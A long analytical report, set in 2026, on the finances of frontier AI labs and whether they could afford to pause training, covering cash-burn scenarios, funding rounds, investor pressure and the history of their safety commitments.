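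### A paused lab's cash, worked through

The cash position of a paused lab depends on four amounts:

Yearly change in cash = revenue − compute owed − other costs + income from resold capacity

The example below uses Anthropic's figures for the twelve months from October 1, 2026, and supposes that it stopped training on the first day and did not start again that year. It rests on these assumptions:

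- Revenue starts at the third-quarter level, which is $67.8 billion a year.
- The lab pays the $69.8 billion of compute that falls due and buys no more. It drops the SpaceX contracts as soon as it can.
- Other costs stay at the third-quarter level of $18.5 billion a year. This is what remains of operating expenses after taking out compute, stock-based pay and the donation charges. The lab keeps all its staff.
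- Customers pay at once, and the lab has no taxes, interest or building costs beyond those already counted.
- Where the lab loses customers, revenue falls by 20 percent every quarter. That rate is a guess, and far worse than anything in Anthropic's record.
- Where it resells capacity, it frees half of what it has paid for and gets 50 cents on the dollar. Research, training and other uses took at least 73 percent of compute in the first half, so this leaves some for safety research and testing.
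- Where it moves capacity to paying customers instead, it moves only a tenth. Each dollar of that compute earns $3.39, half of what a dollar of serving costs earned in the first half of 2026.

| Case | Revenue | Compute owed | Other costs | Resale income | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady revenue | $67.8bn | $69.8bn | $18.5bn | None | −$20.5bn |
| Revenue lost to rivals | $40.0bn | $69.8bn | $18.5bn | None | −$48.3bn |
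| Steady revenue, capacity resold | $67.8bn | $69.8bn | $18.5bn | $17.5bn | −$3.0bn |
| Revenue lost, capacity resold | $40.0bn | $69.8bn | $18.5bn | $17.5bn | −$30.8bn |
| Capacity moved to customers | $91.5bn | $69.8bn | $18.5bn | None | +$3.2bn |

Anthropic could pay for any of these years. It had $96 billion in cash at the end of September, by Scherer's count, and it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares in November. That makes at least $196 billion, not counting its credit line or short-term investments, and the worst case would use only a quarter of it.

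A pause would be harder to sustain in later years, as Anthropic's payments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue held steady and Anthropic resold none of its compute, an indefinite pause would exhaust the $196 billion after about 3.6 years. If revenue fell as in the second case and then leveled off, the money would last about 2.4 years. Both estimates are probably too short, since some of the later payments are conditional and may never fall due, and no board would wait until the money ran out before cutting costs. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, has little effect on these estimates because the lab pays for the same compute either way and can use most of it for something else.

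Resale affects the result more than anything else a paused lab could control. If revenue holds steady and the lab can sublet half its capacity, it breaks even at a resale price of 59 cents on the dollar. At 30 cents it burns about $10 billion. The last case looks even better, but it depends on customers buying $23.7 billion more of the existing models. Anthropic's rush for short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that some of that demand existed, though it could fade as rivals' models improved.

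The steady case also has to be compared with what would have happened without a pause. Anthropic needs revenue of $88.3 billion to cover the year's compute and other costs, 30 percent above its third-quarter rate. Cape Fear Advisors set out two revenue paths for the four quarters after September. The slower path reaches $81.7 billion, which leaves Anthropic $6.6 billion short even without a pause. The faster path reaches $193.6 billion, which leaves more than $100 billion to spare before Anthropic pays for the extra capacity that so much growth would need. A pause with steady revenue would therefore mean between $14 billion and $126 billion in lost sales. This lost growth is most of the cash cost of a pause, and nobody can know its size in advance.

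### When a pause saves money

Skeptics can fairly argue that a paused lab should burn less cash, because training is its largest expense. If Anthropic had stopped training in the third quarter, for example, it could have used its research machines to serve customers and avoided much of the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute. If it had needed none of that compute and sales had stayed the same, its $567 million operating loss would have been a $4.4 billion profit.

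Anthropic's ability to cut compute spending during a pause is shrinking. The company plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity on long contracts as its dedicated data centers open. This should raise its margins, but it also commits the company to years of payments, whereas it could drop its short-term compute within months. By 2028, a pause will save Anthropic less than it would have in 2026, unless the company writes more flexibility into its next contracts.

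OpenAI has less financial room to pause. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In July it told investors to expect negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The $20 billion it was trying to raise in early December would cover about six months of its expected cash burn in 2027.

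OpenAI is still private and does not file a schedule of what it owes. In November 2025 Altman put its compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, without separating firm contracts from plans. Without that breakdown or a schedule, we can't repeat the calculation for Anthropic, but we can make a rougher one from OpenAI's forecasts. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Adding its expected cash burn gives planned spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

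Suppose OpenAI paused for the whole of 2027 and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $40 billion a year. If it still spent the planned $145 billion, it would burn $105 billion. If it held spending at this year's $80 billion, it would burn $40 billion, the same amount it expects to burn without a pause. The $65 billion difference is the spending increase it plans for next year, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of that is already under contract.

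## How each funding round ties a lab to the next

OpenAI can pay for 2027 out of cash it already has. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the company's cash at more than $100 billion, and OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. After that it will depend on investors. It forecast burning $278 billion through 2030, about $233 billion of it after 2026. If that forecast holds, OpenAI will have to raise about $133 billion beyond its current cash by the end of 2030, more than six times the size of the round it was trying to close in December. The price of each round will affect how easily it can sell the next.

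### From one price to the next

Anthropic sold new shares about every five months between September 2025 and November 2026. The September and February figures below come from *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and the November figure is third-quarter revenue times four.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
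|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Just over $5 billion | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| By June 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | About $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in this period and its revenue about thirteenfold. Investors had paid for growth in advance, and the growth came. To justify $1.5 trillion, it has to come again:

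1. Buyers who want the 12 percent yearly return that Rolfes assumed need the company to be worth about $1.9 trillion in two years.
2. Investors usually pay a lower multiple once growth slows. At ten times revenue instead of 22, a company worth $1.9 trillion needs revenue of about $188 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic has now. Its banks were forecasting slightly more than that for 2028.
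3. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute. At that rate, revenue of $188 billion requires about $109 billion of compute a year, up from $39 billion.
4. Anthropic has to sign for the capacity before customers pay for it. If the revenue comes late, the company must borrow or sell more shares, and new investors will compare its results with the last price.

A pause would slow the lab's revenue after the lab had already signed contracts for the capacity. It would also be hard to fit between rounds, since a year-long pause at any time in the period the table covers would have overlapped with at least two share sales.

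So far, though, Anthropic has raised money long before needing it and has spent little of what it raised. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calculated that the company earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, more than its operating loss. The cash was still useful, because suppliers hesitate to build data centers for a customer that might not be able to pay. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the companies building for Anthropic look at its credit rating rather than its share price.

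### What a down round does

Suppose a lab has one billion shares. Investors in its last round bought 100 million of them at $1,000 each, which valued the lab at $1 trillion. Founders, employees and earlier investors own the other 900 million. The lab now needs another $50 billion, and the table shows how much of the company the owners of those 900 million shares keep.

| Terms of the new sale | New shares sold | Extra shares for last-round investors | Stake left to everyone else |
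|---|---|---|---|
| Same price | 50 million | None | 85.7% |
| Half the price, no protection | 100 million | None | 81.8% |
| Half the price, weighted-average protection | 100 million | 4.8 million | 81.5% |
| Half the price, full ratchet | 100 million | 100 million | 75.0% |

Investors in private companies often negotiate protection against a lower price later. A full ratchet gives them as many shares as their money would have bought at the new price. The more common weighted-average protection also considers how many cheap shares the company sells:

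New conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + shares actually sold)

In the example, that is $1,000 × 1,050 ÷ 1,100, or about $955, so 100 million shares become 104.8 million. Without a full ratchet, dilution does modest harm because the lab is selling only a small part of itself. The owners lose far more because the price of the shares they keep has halved.

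A lower share price cuts employees' pay, because labs pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the shares fall below that price, the options are worth little, and the lab has to grant more of them or pay more cash to stop people leaving for a rival.

Lenders may charge a weaker borrower more, ask for collateral or stop lending. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a clause of this kind in one of Anthropic's contracts. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for chip rent. The notes carry interest of 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After five years, $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion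 at the higher one. A paused lab could use such notes to save cash, but the interest would be expensive.

OpenAI is raising its current round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an increase of almost half from $852 billion in March. Dina reported that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. Anyone who joined the current round would then have a loss on paper, which gives new investors a good reason to hesitate. Those who bought in March could still be well ahead.

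### Money that arrives only on conditions

Labs often announce money that they have not yet received. Seven suppliers promised to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, but only if the public offering went through, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Google's purchase partly fulfilled an earlier commitment, so some of the $26 billion had already been promised.

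Other conditions concern a lab's performance. In April, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more as the companies reached certain milestones. Rijo reports that these milestones depend on amounts of computing capacity, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the capacity amounts and revenue targets in the public copies, so outsiders can't tell how long a pause could last before Anthropic lost any of this money.

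Amazon's investment in OpenAI was conditional too. Amazon took part in the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had said it would invest $15 billion first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The Information reported in February that the conditions might be a listing or the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. If the final contract has the same terms, OpenAI's decision to delay its listing could also delay the $35 billion, far more than the $20 billion it was struggling to raise. A condition based on artificial general intelligence would discourage restraint even more directly, because it would pay the lab for the progress that a pause slows.

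### Suppliers who invest in their customers

All seven buyers of the $26 billion in shares sell chips or computing capacity that Anthropic uses. Cape Fear Advisors lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Some of the investments are linked to sales. AMD promised to invest up to $5 billion as part of a hardware supply agreement, and its share purchase counts toward that amount. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

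People call this circular financing because the supplier's money can come back to it as sales. The arrangement makes demand for chips look stronger than it would if customers had to raise all their money elsewhere. But suppliers don't pay most of Anthropic's bills. The $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of the $69.8 billion in compute payments due in the year after September 2026. Suppliers can also lose the money they invest.

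For a lab considering a pause, the more important effect is that suppliers who invest in it have reason to care about its valuation as well as its orders. Amazon holds shares in Anthropic and notes that convert into more, together worth about $289 billion at the offering price. If a pause reduced the share price by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on paper, more than a quarter of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it over many years.

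These partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they cannot order Anthropic to speed up, but they can decide whether to invest again. Outsiders have trouble tracing the money. Cape Fear Advisors compared 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships and found only four in which Anthropic and its partner each named the other.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn sell-off

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI told investors that month that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had reported to them a month before. Investors also complained that its finances were opaque and that it was burning cash too quickly.

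On October 27, *Anthropic IPO leads AI's $235 billion dealmaking blitz* (Primack, 2026) still described a boom. Three days later, AI shares fell sharply at the end of a week in which investors had questioned whether data centers would earn enough to justify their cost. Some of OpenAI's investors reduced their planned investments, and the company cut its target to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). It received $11 billion on November 6, but in early December it was still looking for the rest and had given investors more time.

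Anthropic sold its shares in the same market. By November 18 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies weighted toward technology, was 13 percent below its October peak. Investors had still ordered almost seven times the number of shares on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and priced them at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). But Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

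| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $11 billion secured of up to $20 billion | About $105 billion, including $26 billion from suppliers |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offering, $1.4 trillion in early December |
| Cash | More than $100 billion | At least $196 billion |
| Compute commitments through 2030 | About $750 billion | $447.5 billion |
| Cash as a share of those commitments | About 13% | About 44% |

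The $1.5 trillion includes shares that Anthropic may issue later, for example to employees and to Amazon. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.10 trillion if only existing shares are counted.

Because of the sell-off, the existing owners of both labs had to give up a larger share of their company to raise the same amount of money. For every $10 billion raised, OpenAI's owners give up 0.80 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 12 percent more than the 0.71 percent they would have given up at $1.4 trillion. Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion over the summer. At $1.5 trillion, its owners gave up a third more of the company for each dollar raised than they would have at $2 trillion.

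By this measure, the cost of money rose more for Anthropic, but it sold more shares than planned while OpenAI struggled to find buyers. OpenAI's restated revenue, its heavy losses and competition for the same investors probably explain much of that difference, which the fall in the market can't explain. One person who had invested in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

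Borrowing was a difficult alternative. *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) reports that financing costs were rising by mid-November. Lenders charge OpenAI more because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

OpenAI has moved its own listing to the first half of 2027. Altman told Fortune in September that going public then would be "ill-advised". Randall (2026) reports the remark in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, alongside Altman's view that the industry should pace development so that society has time to adapt. Safety is therefore a plausible reason for the delay, but Altman's words do not establish that it was the main one, and OpenAI's finances would have been reason enough to wait.

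They also make it harder for OpenAI to pause. Deutscher reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Investors who have just seen a new model revive growth will want to know when the next one is coming.

### Labs with a parent to pay for them

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group do not have to persuade new investors to accept a price in a funding round, because their parent companies can pay for a delay out of profits. Microsoft, another company of this size, generated $58 billion in cash from its operations in a single quarter, more than OpenAI expects to burn in all of 2026.

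A parent company's shareholders can still put pressure on its lab, but in late October they were worried about too much spending. Several large technology companies reported or forecast capital spending below analysts' estimates that week. Lower spending on data centers shows that shareholders do not always push for speed, though it is not the same as restraint for safety. The parent's managers may still push for speed if they think a rival's AI could take customers from their main business.

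xAI's position is unusual because SpaceX, its parent, makes money from a competitor. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June, or $86.2 billion after its banks sold extra shares. Its prospectus describes a contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, as Cape Fear Advisors notes. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times xAI's annualized revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX could slow xAI down and keep collecting the rent. An industry-wide pause would be worse for it, because Anthropic might then end the contract.

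### Does a listing loosen the pressure or tighten it?

The main advantage of a public listing is that shareholders cannot ask the company for their money back. Anthropic's valuation fell by about $100 billion in the two weeks after its offering, but the company lost no cash. A lab with enough cash can wait for a better market, but OpenAI needed new money while prices were falling, so it had to accept less money at a lower price.

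Anthropic announced its short training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the new shareholders reacted calmly. In its prospectus, the company had asked buyers not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms", and a trust and the founders hold most of the control.

Now that Anthropic is listed, investors also reprice it every trading day instead of every few months, and employees see the value of their pay rise and fall with the share price. The company must publish results every quarter, so a slowdown like the one in the third quarter becomes public within weeks.

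Quarterly reporting could encourage a lab to pause training, since cutting research spending raises profit immediately. But investors who pay 22 times revenue for a company are paying for growth, and most would probably give up that profit to keep the company growing.

For now, Anthropic's listing has, on balance, eased the pressure not to slow down, because the company has enough cash to fund a pause of several years. That will change as its compute payments rise, especially if it borrows to meet them. Going public would probably help OpenAI less. An offering as large as SpaceX's $75 billion would cover a little over half of the $133 billion OpenAI still needs by 2030, so it would have to raise more money while its share price was publicly visible.

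## What labs have done when safety commitments met financial pressure

Anthropic has enough cash to pause for years, but a company that can afford to pause may still decide not to. Since 2023, labs have had to choose several times between a safety commitment and a large sum of money. Most of the cases below involve Anthropic, partly because it has made so many of its promises in public.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

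In 2023, before OpenAI restructured, a nonprofit board controlled it. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return. In its charter, the company promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

On Friday, November 17, four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. At the time, Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, and employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and by Monday Microsoft had offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board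 resigned. Altman was back within five days, three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, and the share sale went ahead early the next year.

The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman had not asked anyone to slow down, though people often cite the episode as the time money defeated safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that they fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so safety did play some part. The motives of the employees who backed Altman are also hard to separate. Many were loyal to him, and the board never properly explained its decision to them, but they also stood to lose a share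 sale that would have made some of them rich.

The crisis is much better evidence about who held power at OpenAI. The board could legally fire the chief executive, but most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could quit. A board that ordered a long pause against the staff's wishes would face the same threat.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces the policy's history. The first version said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for the safeguards in place. It also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. One longtime critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen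 times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses' crew bound him so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its safety policy with looser descriptions. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with safety goals that it called nonbinding, regular risk reports with outside review in some cases, and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

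Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if the careful labs stop, the labs with the weakest protections will lead. GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and thought an honest admission was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that many companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy the retreat.

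*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a financial explanation. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion, and a pause would have interrupted the growth that investors were paying for. The essay adds that each time Anthropic weakened the policy, its valuation was higher than the time before. That is true, but the valuation rose so steadily that almost any change in those years would fit the pattern. Anthropic had already announced the $30 billion round on February 12, so it did not need the revision to close the deal. It may have been thinking of the next round, though no investor is on record as asking for the change.

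Competition would explain the revision even without pressure from investors, since a lab funded entirely by a government or a billionaire could also fear losing the lead to a careless rival. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because a rival that pulls ahead takes revenue as well as influence.

Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause development, though it may still choose to. Its prospectus said that it might slow or stop development if the risks exceeded the available safeguards, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). According to Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision by judging whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. If the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim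 that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses, the board and a separate trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve.

By June, traders on a prediction market gave about a 2 percent chance that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy, down from about a third when the policy was new. Five months later, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though that may not count as a pause under the market's rules.

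### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different commitment and lost money by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal limited how a customer could use a model, not the pace of development, but it tested whether the company would give up revenue for a safety position.

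In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the United States had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company lost a $200 million contract and told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk.

The contract was small for a company that took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. The greater danger was that other customers would leave to stay on good terms with the government. Annualized revenue more than tripled between February and June, so newer customers more than replaced any who did. Investors more than doubled their valuation of the company over the same months.

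Investors may still have disliked the dispute. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this, particularly if a dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it again. The dispute did return to the news before the listing, when a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Nolan found a warning in the prospectus that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

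In November investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, not the $2 trillion they had expected over the summer. Slower growth explains the lower figure better than the dispute does, because the dispute was already public when investors expected $2 trillion. Now Finance's *【Anthropic】紐約市審計長去信CEO 促叫停IPO直至解決安全疑慮* (2026) reports that some investors began to consider the lower figure after Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter revenue in mid-October.

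*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the refusal helped sales, because businesses want AI from a company they can trust. The refusal may have won some customers, but Anthropic's programming tools were selling so quickly that year that any effect, good or bad, would be hard to see.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos, to the general public. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company offered it by invitation, through a program called Project Glasswing, to organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. By June about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries had access.

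Anthropic gave up the money that everyone else would have paid for the model, and outsiders cannot estimate how much that was. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, even though most customers could not use its best model for most of that quarter. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. If a request triggers the biology or cybersecurity filters, an older and weaker model answers instead.

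The decision probably cost Anthropic less than it seems to have. The company was short of computing power, as its expensive short-term purchases in the following quarter showed. A lab with too little computing power cannot serve every customer who wants its largest model, so it loses less by restricting access than a lab with idle machines would. Invitation-only access may also have made the model more attractive to the large companies that got it. Safety was a sufficient reason for the limits, but Anthropic did not have to accept a clear and heavy loss to impose them.

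Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it did so because Amazon's chief executive had taken a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to the White House. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, so a shareholder with billions of dollars at stake helped bring about the withdrawal. Its motives are unclear, since it also sells its own AI models and has cloud customers to protect. At least five other companies raised the matter with senior officials within a day.

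In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) described the government's power to shut the models down as a problem for the share sale. The suspension lasted several weeks and probably ran into the third quarter, so it may be another reason revenue growth slowed. Investors still took part in the November offering.

### An investor and a researcher ask for caution

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees the finances of the city's public pension funds. On October 14 he wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its public offering until it had fully answered the safety and governance concerns it had raised itself. Levine argued that Amodei's call for caution about the pace of AI should also apply to the timing of the listing, as Eastmoney's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) reports. He also warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could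 badly damage the share price.

Anthropic contacted Levine within two days of the letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). It filed its prospectus on October 26, and its shares began trading five weeks after the letter. Levine had little leverage because Anthropic did not need the pension funds' money to complete the listing, though the funds might become long-term shareholders afterward. The city's exposure to Anthropic was less than $10 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, and the public offering raised more than 8,000 times that amount.

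Levine's concerns went beyond AI. In May he had joined New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund in a letter to SpaceX, whose planned governance they considered far too favorable to management (New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026)). Some of the pressure on Anthropic therefore came from an ordinary worry about shareholders' rights.

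Delaying the listing would not necessarily have slowed Anthropic's research. It would have delayed raising about $105 billion, leaving Anthropic with about half the cash it would otherwise have had to finance a pause.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. In posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

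State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 percent, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Some people suspected a publicity stunt before the listing. The article calls that unlikely, because no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment research to tell the world that there is no plan.

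Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His account is first-hand evidence of competitive pressure, but only indirect evidence of pressure from investors. A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Coxon may have hastened the essay, but Amodei gave other reasons for it, and it was long enough that he had probably started writing it before the resignation.

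Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared the concern. Another State of AI prediction had been that the company's lawyers would instead recast the danger as a matter of regulation, liability and reputation. The shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

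### Do commitments give way as the sums grow?

Anthropic has both dropped and added safety commitments as the sums at stake have grown, which suggests that larger sums do not always weaken commitments. Amodei seemed to fear that they would. In a January essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI the "trap", as Quartz reported, and a month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But in the autumn, when the company was worth the most, it added new commitments, such as a 14-day wait before a new model may do research.

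Investors gave Anthropic record sums while it kept warning of disaster, but this is weak evidence that they don't mind restraint, because Anthropic's restraint had cost them very little. The table compares what each commitment would have cost with what Anthropic did. The percentages come from the earlier estimates for a lab worth $1.25 trillion.

| Commitment | Likely cost of keeping it | What Anthropic did |
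|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, with billions more at risk | Kept it |
| Invitation-only access to Mythos | Unknown, but reduced by the shortage of compute | Kept it, and sold a safeguarded model of the same class |
| A training delay of six weeks or more | About 1 to 8 percent of valuation for six weeks | Announced it in November |
| A pause for as long as safeguards lag behind | About 11 to 46 percent of valuation if it lasted a year | Dropped it before it applied |

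Anthropic has so far kept its cheaper commitments and dropped the pause commitment, which could have become very expensive. This fits both readings and suggests that a commitment's cost matters more than the company's size. However, the pattern comes from four decisions at one lab, and the pause commitment was also the only one of the four that depended heavily on what rivals did.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* instead distinguishes restraint that outsiders can see from restraint that they can't. It argues that customers and investors noticed the refusal to the Pentagon, but that SaferAI's lower grades, which were public during two funding rounds, had no apparent effect on the price. The November delay also fits this account, because Anthropic announced it and its shares rose. If the essay is right, financial pressure will do the most harm in decisions that a lab never has to publish, such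 as how long to test a model before training the next one.

Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a lab's board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the effects on computing bills, cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. This would show in advance whether the lab could afford to wait. Anthropic has more than enough cash to do so. If revenue held steady, 90 days without training would use only about $5 billion of its reserves.

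Staff pay could make it harder for Anthropic to delay a model. Its employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the company's trust in a dispute over delaying a model. OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in five days when their shares were at stake. Anthropic's staff might instead support a delay, since about one in ten of them signed the petition for pacing on its first day, and Hubinger agreed with Coxon without leaving his job.

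## Gulf and other sovereign money in frontier labs

Some of the labs' investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states. In the Gulf, most of their money comes from oil and gas. Such a fund can wait decades for a return, so it could in principle fund a lab through a long pause. But its government may want data centers and chips that a pause would delay.

### Who owns what

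Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has invested most widely. Its investment firm MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The sovereign fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42.

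The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has joined three of Anthropic's funding rounds, according to Zawya. Singapore's state investor GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the $65 billion round in May, which Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, joined. MEXC reports that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), QIA and Oman's state fund backed Elon Musk's companies before they merged into SpaceX.

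| Investor | State | Labs or parent companies backed | What is public about the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, Musk's companies | Joined Anthropic's rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 |
| PIF | Saudi Arabia | Musk's companies | Wanted a larger stake before SpaceX's listing |
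| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Led one round and co-led another |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Joined the May 2026 round |

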